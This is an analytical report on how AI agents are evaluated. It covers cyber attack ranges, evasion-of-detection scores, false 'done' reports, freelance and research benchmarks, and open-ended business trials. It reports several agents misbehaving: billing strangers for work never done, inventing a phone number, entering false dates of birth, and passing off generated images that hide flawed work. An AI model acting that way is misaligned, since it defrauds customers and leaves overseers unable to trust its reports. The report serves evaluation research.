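Agents have improved markedly since spring. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Zero Energy is harder. It has stronger security controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that its designers planted no route, so the agents had to find their own. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. None of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. Like the agents in the July 2026 incident,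 they had a definite goal to work back from, unlike an agent told to grow a business.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. A configuration error let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and a Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users, unlike most companies' systems. But the institute notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the results.

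Most important for adaptation, nobody was defending the network. Its machines ran automated protection, but it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. Zero Energy was therefore difficult but mostly passive. A weakness that an agent found in the second hour was still there in the tenth, and a failed attempt lost the agent only time. The agents never had to hide from someone looking for them or change their plan because a defender had disconnected a machine.

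Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intrusion and ending it. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would have about a 20% chance of finishing before the team stopped it (0.9^15.4), and one that takes 42.6 hours would have about a 1% chance. Two models that both succeeded in every completed run could therefore have very different chances of success against an active security team if one worked more slowly. The 10% is invented, and an agent that knew somebody was watching might work faster or more quietly.

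The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate cyber tasks. In simulated network attacks, Astra's average success rate was 100% and Sol's was 94%. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In evasion, the ability to avoid detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. So skill at breaking in can grow quickly while skill at hiding barely changes, and the institute's result mostly reflects skill at breaking in.

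Speed may partly make up for poor concealment. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective and adapted when something blocked them. From a compromised machine at the network's edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

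Tests of human attackers against live defenders offer a comparison for AI agents. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sent its red team against two operators of critical infrastructure at the same time. The red team attacks organisations with their consent to test them. One operator's security team caught the first malicious program and took affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other operator, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The red team took over the main Windows network at both operators and reached the systems each considered most sensitive.

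Live defenders therefore do not guarantee safety, even when they react within minutes. If AI agents can regroup as well as CISA's red team did, adding a security team to Zero Energy might only slow them. The two organisations also differed so much that testing an agent against one security team would poorly predict how it would do against another.

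## Judging when work is finished and good enough

An agent that writes a report for a client has to decide for itself whether the report is good enough to send. It gets no signal that it has finished, unlike an agent that breaks into a test network, which can see when it controls the target systems. A bad decision about whether the report is ready can waste all the agent's earlier good work.

### When another check is worth its cost

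A sensible agent goes on working while the expected value of another check or improvement exceeds its cost. For a check, the rule is:

check again if: chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an agent has drafted a report with a 20% chance of containing a serious error, which would cost the client $500. A check costs $10 and finds the error, if there is one, 60% of the time. The check is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.6 × $500, or $60. If it finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to 0.08/0.88, or about 9%, and the next check is worth less.

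| Clean checks so far | Chance of a serious error | Value of another check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $60 |
| 1 | 9% | $27 |
| 2 | 4% | $12 |
| 3 | 2% | $5 |

In this example, the agent should stop after three checks that find no error, because a fourth would take more effort than it is worth. This assumes that repairs take no effort and that every check is equally likely to find the error.

An agent can go wrong by stopping too soon or by never stopping. Overconfidence leads it to stop too soon. If the agent puts the chance of a mistake at 2% when it is really 20%, even the first check seems worth only $6, so the agent sends the report unchecked and leaves the client with an expected loss of $100.

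An agent that ignores the cost of its own tokens may never stop, because almost any further check seems worth making. It may also overestimate how much its checks will find. If it misread the client's question, it will probably misread it again each time it rereads the report, so repeated checks won't catch the error. The AI Village's agents similarly kept adding to their scavenger hunt without weighing each improvement against the delay. In a bounded task, the token budget eventually ends such a run, but a real business may keep paying for it.

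### When "done" is wrong

An agent that stops too soon will often report success. This false report misleads the client even if the agent believes it.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and succeeds at 100. It says "done" after 95 of the successes and 40 of the failures. The client receives 135 reports of success, about 70% of which are true. Nothing in the reports shows which 40 are false, so the client has to check all 135 or risk relying on failed work.

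On harder work the same agent's word is worth less, even if it is no more careless about claiming success:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Share of "done" reports that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 5% | 11% |

If half of an agent's attempts succeed, it can claim success after only 5% of its failures, not 40%, for "done" to be right 95% of the time. The problem grows with the length of a project. If an agent builds something from ten parts, and each "done" has an independent 70% chance of being right, all ten parts are sound only 3% of the time.

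### Code that passes its tests

A programming agent could stop when the tests pass. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared that standard with holistic grading, in which people judge whether the work is usable. Agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Staff judged one randomly chosen run per task on whether the project could merge the code into its main version without substantial extra work. The code often functioned correctly but wasn't easy to use as it stood, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor general quality. METR had spent a few hours refining the agents' instructions, particularly on testing and on how to submit the work, so a lack of guidance doesn't fully explain these faults.

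METR ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), with people who decide whether to merge code. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

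Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Some patches that passed the tests broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, so fussiness about style doesn't explain all of the gap. METR found much the same gap under a looser standard, which accepted a patch if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

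Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this error by having maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. In this sample, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

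The study provides weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and doesn't regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

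The 68% figure matters for agents too, because it means that even experts don't agree on exactly what counts as "good enough". The maintainers judged the human patches about 90% of the way to ready on average, so much of their disagreement with the original decisions concerned the last few improvements. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes the general point that people may not agree on whether finished work was done well. An agent has to know what the particular reviewer cares about, or submit the patch and learn from the reply, because it can't learn that reviewer's standard by studying its own code more closely.

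### Freelance work that a client would accept

A client who orders a ring design or an advertisement has no test suite to check the result. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how often agents can do such work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields that together took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

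One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and a client would not have accepted the result as finished.

The table gives the five highest scores from the July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

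| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% |

The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released less than a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from better scaffolds. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, partly because its tokens cost more. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure first published. 新智元 explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining ones. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current rate is probably higher.

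The projects paid $600 on average. At $150 per attempt and a 15.8% success rate, an acceptable deliverable from Fable 5 would cost up to about $950, not counting the client's time spent picking it out from the failures.

An agent given a freelance project still gets a good deal of information about what the finished work should look like. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained. The ring project, for example, came with a photograph and a table of measurements. An agent told to grow a business would have to set its own standard before it could check its work.

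Scores look much higher when graders give credit for partial success. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results against a list of criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. This doesn't mean that the models could finish 65% of the tasks, since a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unfit to publish.

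### How often agents approve bad work

The Center for AI Safety found that its agents tended to overrate their own work and rarely examined it critically. It therefore paired each worker with a critic, a separate agent that opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief. The worker revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. This improved the results, which suggests that the workers could fix some of the faults once the critic pointed them out.

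The Center doesn't publish a rate of false completion, but its figures allow a rough estimate. It set the budgets so that not too many projects would reach the limit. If a fifth of Fable 5's projects reached it, the critic approved the other 80%. People accepted 15.8% of all the projects, so at most about one in five of the critic's approvals could have been right. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and a critic might also approve work it judged to be below a professional's. But even if half the projects had reached the budget limit, the estimate would stay below one in three.

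In one experiment, the Center built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge's threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. The Center then used the judge to evaluate the work of two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Most that the judge could have got right |
|---|---|---|---|
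| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% of its acceptances |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% of its acceptances |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every project that people accepted. If it rejected some of those, even fewer of its acceptances were right. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help a developer compare models, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular piece of work is ready to send.

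One bathroom design shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was a bare, misshapen block. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. The Center argues that AI judges miss such flaws because checking the work requires the same skill with professional software that the agents doing the work lack.

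### METR's tests of judgment

An agent also has to choose what to check. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it chose poorly when deciding which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. More checking can't correct a poor choice of measure, because every check uses that same measure.

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment on two tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation requires anticipating what its results would reveal, and no program can check that.

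The reported results seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements could be true if the bar stands for basic competence, since a design could then clear it and still not be one METR would want to run. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so the conflict remains unresolved. The quoted grades are METR's own words and describe a clear improvement in a year, but they don't show that a model has yet designed an evaluation METR would use.

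In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset METR used in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and then Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built the LMCA dataset from 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. They assume that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the point it attacks is to the argument and how strongly it undermines that point. Four raters gave one critique of approval voting strength ratings from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings all fell between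 0.27 and 0.35.

A typical item presents a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry her.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave it an overall rating at or near zero, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise introduces the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one at 0.95 or higher. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, mistakenly rated the strength of the first critique at 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that showing a model worked examples prevented some of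 these failures but not all.

The score depends on how far the model's ratings differ from an expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the weights:

loss = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

Each Δ is the difference between the two ratings, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the worst possible score. Dead weight is the irrelevant part of a critique, and "single issue" measures whether the critique makes only one objection. If the expert rates the clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight.

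Opus 4 rated the bad critique 1 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while the main expert rated it 1, 0 and 0. The difference in centrality × strength adds 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the loss, and the difference in correctness adds 0.1. If Opus 4's overall rating was also 0.9, that adds 0.45, for a total of 0.73.

A model could do well on LMCA by recognising the style of the critiques, without judging the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the experts themselves are almost always strong. If METR did use this dataset, models performed worse than people even with that shortcut available.

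### Whether training can supply the judgment

Training on verifiable rewards does little to teach a model to judge when its work is finished and good enough. Two patches that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if a maintainer would merge one and reject the other.

A simple reward can also encourage false completion. Suppose an agent earns 1 for work that passes the check and 0 for anything else, including an honest admission that it has failed. If it thinks its work has a 5% chance of passing, it expects 0.05 from submitting the work as finished and nothing from admitting failure, so it does better to submit. A penalty for false claims changes this. With a penalty of c and a chance of success p, claiming success pays only if:

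p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If an agent earns 1 point for correctly claiming success and 0 for making no claim, a 1-point penalty for false claims makes claiming success worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A 9-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. But the developer can apply the penalty only with a reliable way to detect false claims, which open-ended work lacks.

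Recent progress fits this account. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

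Developers can reward a model for things other than passing a test. They can train it on people's ratings of its work, or have experts write rubrics and another model grade against them. In the SCOPE system, a judge model already writes a scoring guide for each open-ended task. Cooper and colleagues made their dataset partly to help improve AI's reasoning on questions without a known answer.

Models have improved at work that no program can check. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, as judged by people, rose sixfold in less than a year. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. They found that AI had mostly improved continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. These results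 are evidence against the idea that models stop improving on tasks that can't be checked automatically. They don't show that training on ratings caused the progress, because practice on checkable tasks may carry over to other work, and better scaffolds also contributed.

Such training can only be as good as its grader. If a developer had rewarded GPT-5.5 whenever the Center's AI judge accepted its work, at least 65% of the rewards would have gone to deliverables that people rejected. GPT-5.5 might have been rewarded for a picture that hides a misshapen 3D model, and training would then have made it hide such flaws more often.

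Human raters would catch more of these tricks, but they are slow. Experts took 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short item in LMCA. At ten minutes each, the dataset's 1,458 ratings represent about 243 hours of work. Opening and inspecting a 3D project could easily take longer than rating a short item. People also tend to reward what pleases them. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model can have worse judgment if its developer trained it harder to appease users.

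A developer could collect fewer human ratings by using them to train a critic, which would then grade the rest of the work. The Center's critic was useful even though it probably approved far too much. But the developer would need fresh human ratings for each generation of models, because the Center's judge matched human ratings on the models used to calibrate it but accepted more than twice as much work as people did from the next models.

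## Scoring tasks that have no fixed end

A freelance job can be scored on delivery, when the client opens the files and decides whether to accept them. Running a shop has no final delivery, so testers have to choose a day to stop, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose one agent spends $200 on a website and then earns $10 a day from it, while another does nothing. After 3 days the first agent is $170 behind. After 20 days they are even, and after 90 days the first is $700 ahead.

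Open-ended trials are also few, because each one takes weeks and real money, and nobody can rerun them under the same conditions. Santa Picked Up, one of Claude Fable 5.2's businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, made four of the model's 11 sales between 30 November and 3 December. A repeat in March would need a different idea and different customers.

Evaluators have mostly used four kinds of score: a running total such as profit, the number and kind of human interventions, experts' judgment of the work and its record, and a comparison with people given the same brief.

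### What a profit figure can support

Profit is easy to measure, but it covers only the money that passes through the account. It can't be the only score, because it rises when someone pays a false invoice. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. If they had paid 3% of that, about $360, Qwen would have come first by revenue, since no other agent had earned anything from a customer.

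Profit also varies widely between businesses. The table uses the losses Andon Labs published for Make Me a Million-Bench, in which each model ran five businesses.

| Model | Losses, smallest to largest | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | $95 | $43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | $171 | $76 |
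| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | $73 | $33 |

The standard deviation, s, measures how widely a model's businesses spread around their mean. Dividing it by √5 gives the standard error, which estimates how far luck typically moves a mean of five. For the gap between two models, the formula combines both spreads:

standard error of the gap = √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5)

For Claude and GPT this comes to about $88. The gap between their means is $113, only 1.3 times as large. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that big would occur by chance about one time in four. Much of the gap comes from one business, funeral programmes, on which Claude lost $503. Without it, Claude's mean loss would be $128 and the gap would be $38.

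Ranks are less sensitive to one bad result, and they favour GPT somewhat more. Across all 25 pairings of a Claude business with a GPT business, the Claude business lost more in 21. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, about one time in ten, so this is still weak evidence.

The trial settles only one of the three possible comparisons, the one between GPT and Gemini. They are $167 apart with a standard error of $54, a ratio of 3.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. Claude and Gemini are $54 apart with a standard error of $83, so their order could easily reverse.

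With the same spread in results, each model would need about 24 businesses for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $113 between Claude and GPT, for a total of 48 businesses and $48,000 in starting capital. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the businesses as independent. Each model chose all five of its own businesses, and all fifteen traded during the same three days in what Faisal calls a holiday-skewed market. A different week might have shifted all the results together, which the standard error doesn't account for.

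More businesses would make the ranking more reliable but wouldn't show whether the winner did well. The easiest reference point is the do-nothing baseline, the score an agent would get by taking no action. In Make Me a Million-Bench that score is a profit of zero, and all fifteen businesses did worse. In Vending-Bench 2, the daily fee would use up an idle agent's $500 over the simulated year, so any money a model has left is a gain over doing nothing.

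Charging the real businesses a daily fee would not have made trading worthwhile, because an unavoidable fee lowers the idle agent's score by the same amount as every other agent's. A longer trial might have, but over 77 hours the score favours the model that attempts least. A developer who trained an agent on this score could end up with one that declines to trade.

### Counting how often people step in

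Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose evaluating agents without ranking them. Their open-world evaluations give an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually with live services and real users. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators read the record of the run closely instead of averaging scores. No single feature determines whether an evaluation qualifies. For example, Claude agents wrote a C compiler in a sealed environment, at a cost of about $20,000, and this counts as an open-world evaluation because it was one long task with human help and a qualitative assessment.

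The aim is to find the most that agents can do, so that institutions get some warning before the ability becomes cheap and common. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the method can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University conceived the CRUX project. Its first task required an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw to build a simple phone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides the programming, which was the easy part, the agent had to configure signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and wait for a review it didn't control. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts that the team had opened for it with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

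The agent built an app for breathing exercises and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, at first every five minutes. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

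People intervened five times. The team attributes four of these interventions to Apple's rules, such as a login step that blocks simulated clicks, or to a scaffold crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find credentials it had already received. Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming the scaffold for the crash was a judgment call, and a stricter evaluator could have counted it as a second agent failure.

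The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, a more serious fault that the intervention count missed. Asking the team for a number would have counted as an intervention. The team had told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, and suspects that this may have encouraged it to invent the number. The same problem affects comparisons between models in Make Me a Million-Bench, where GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help and Gemini 4 Neon entered false dates of birth. A simple count would favour Neon.

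Fewer interventions also don't necessarily mean less work for people. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and that each failure will take longer to sort out. For example, if the number of interventions fell from ten to five but their average length rose from six minutes to twenty, the total time would rise from an hour to an hour and forty minutes.

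The outcome was a coarse measure, since Apple approved the app and its store page even though the app's sound switch does nothing and a screenshot on the page has visible formatting errors. One success in one attempt proves that an agent can do the job, but by the usual 95% standard it rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest reporting success per dollar or over repeated attempts where evaluators can afford it.

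They also recommend that evaluators state what ability they are testing, log every intervention, publish the agent's records, watch runs as they happen, rehearse beforehand and report costs. Stating the ability being tested would have prevented some arguments. In an essay version, Kapoor and colleagues write that people disagreed about the C compiler partly because its developer hadn't specified what it was meant to test. The compiler was impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as software, since users complained that it couldn't compile the simplest test program without adjustments.

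### Asking the people who know the answer

CRUX used expert judgment in its second trial. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers, then had researchers who wrote the original papers review the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

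One question was whether a language model's personas can be measured and controlled as positions in a space of traits. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has changed from the data it was built on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model calls and a separate computing budget. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

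The record of what the agents did explains more than the scores alone. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, and the reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled early ideas of their own. But the agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agent working on a detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, on weak evidence, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the detector task in a different scaffold, used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, but its experiments were also too small.

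People intervened three times here too, to repair a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. The last two helped with the work itself, so they would have made a success harder to interpret. The papers failed despite this help, which makes the failure more convincing.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach harshly. Blind review avoids this but is very noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can exploit this noise by submitting many papers and reporting only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer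 who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Experts can also agree that work is bad without agreeing why. Kirgis and colleagues call the agents' failure a lack of creative problem-solving, but some of their co-authors blame faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early idea. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the failure. Kapoor and Narayanan disclose in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, and say they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

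As one safeguard, they collected predictions from twelve collaborators before the trial. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would earn a weak accept or better. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Written forecasts make it harder for evaluators to pretend afterwards that they had expected the result.

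The logs of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and a person would need about 5,000 hours to read one hundred million. The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a handful of runs, even with help from AI tools. Evaluators will therefore miss things, which is one reason to publish the logs.

The trial is also weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. It couldn't include even the strongest model of the summer, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

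### People with the same brief

None of these scores shows whether a capable person would have done better. Shadow evaluations come close to a human comparison, since the original papers answer the same questions. The agents' papers cited 16 and 36 works, against 52 and 69 in the originals, and the agents' paper on personas had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. But the original authors had far longer than six days and used far more computing. The comparison therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that another researcher would have written one with six days and $3,000.

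A fair test would need such researchers or, for Make Me a Million-Bench, human founders given $1,000 and 77 hours. Because people vary, a handful would not be enough. If 24 founders each worked 30 hours at $50 an hour, their pay alone would be $36,000.

"The same brief" is also hard to define. A human founder has friends who might buy something, a credit history and a date of birth. If the rules let founders use these, the trial partly measures the advantages of being a person, but forbidding it makes them work in a way no real founder does.

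### Making the test repeatable

The natural remedy for small samples is to simulate the task and have a program score it. Andon Labs did this for a small shop with Vending-Bench 2, which starts every model from the same position and averages its results over several runs. But the simulation ends after a year and the score is a bank balance, so the task is long but still bounded.

Developers can also train models on any test that a program can grade. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training. Even without deliberate training, a model can learn details of a published test, as when Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the formula Vending-Bench uses for its customers.

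An agent that trains on the test itself, by practising on thousands of varied simulated shops, might well become better at running a real one. But the simulated score doesn't measure how much of that improvement carries over, so somebody still has to run an occasional, expensive trial with real customers.

Shadow evaluations avoid part of the problem by repeating the procedure with new questions. Each unpublished paper whose authors agree supplies a task that no model has been trained on, but each task also takes days of expert time. Replacing the experts with an AI reviewer would save that time, and the reviewer's scores could also be used to train models. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress.

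These results can't show whether an AI reviewer can tell strong papers from weak ones. The agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision, which matches the experts' verdict, but so would a reviewer that rejects everything. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its assessment in their final reports. Mixing strong human papers in with the agents' drafts would be a simple way to test whether the reviewers can tell the difference.

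## Whether longer task horizons predict open-ended abilities

Measuring a model's time horizon is quicker and easier to repeat than a trial with real customers. If a longer horizon reliably came with the ability to choose goals, win customers and judge finished work, evaluators could skip most of these expensive trials.

Any answer has to separate level from slope. The level is how well agents do open-ended work today, and the slope is how fast they are getting better at it. Suppose their horizon on open-ended work is 50 times shorter than on software tasks, but doubles just as often. Open-ended work then follows software with a fixed delay:

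delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

| Gap between the horizons | Delay if both double every 7 months | Delay if both double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 23 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 40 months | 20 months |
| 100 times | 47 months | 24 months |

If both horizons grow at the current pace, even a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of only two years. If open-ended horizons grow more slowly, the delay keeps growing. For example, if software horizons doubled every 4 months and open-ended ones every 20, then in two years the first would grow 64-fold and the second 2.3-fold, widening a 50-fold gap to about 1,400-fold. Poor results on open-ended work today are consistent with both cases, so a single trial can't distinguish them.

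### What a longer task already demands

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributed agents' failures less to missing knowledge than to trouble stringing many actions together. If that diagnosis is right, the task horizon tracks an ability that every long project needs. The transcripts that Kwa and colleagues read support the diagnosis. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. For the later model o1, this was the main fault in only 2 of 32 failed runs, although its failures came on harder tasks. An agent running a shop also has to notice when an action isn't working and try another.

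Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Fithian describes each model with a single number for ability, and his statistical models predict results on groups of tasks that he left out of the fit. However, he assumes that one number is enough and doesn't test it. All of these tasks are also broadly software work, so a strong correlation between debugging and data conversion doesn't show how either relates to finding customers.

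In the same March 2025 post, METR noted that the models of the time couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, and called the link between rising capabilities and real-world impact unclear.

### Messier tasks inside the suite

METR's suite offers a partial test of whether longer task horizons predict open-ended abilities. Kwa and colleagues scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novel situations and an environment that changes while the agent works. Several of these factors resemble the conditions of open-ended work. The researchers then compared agents' results on the messier and cleaner tasks.

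Agents did clearly worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, and no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. But success rose at similar rates in both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one.

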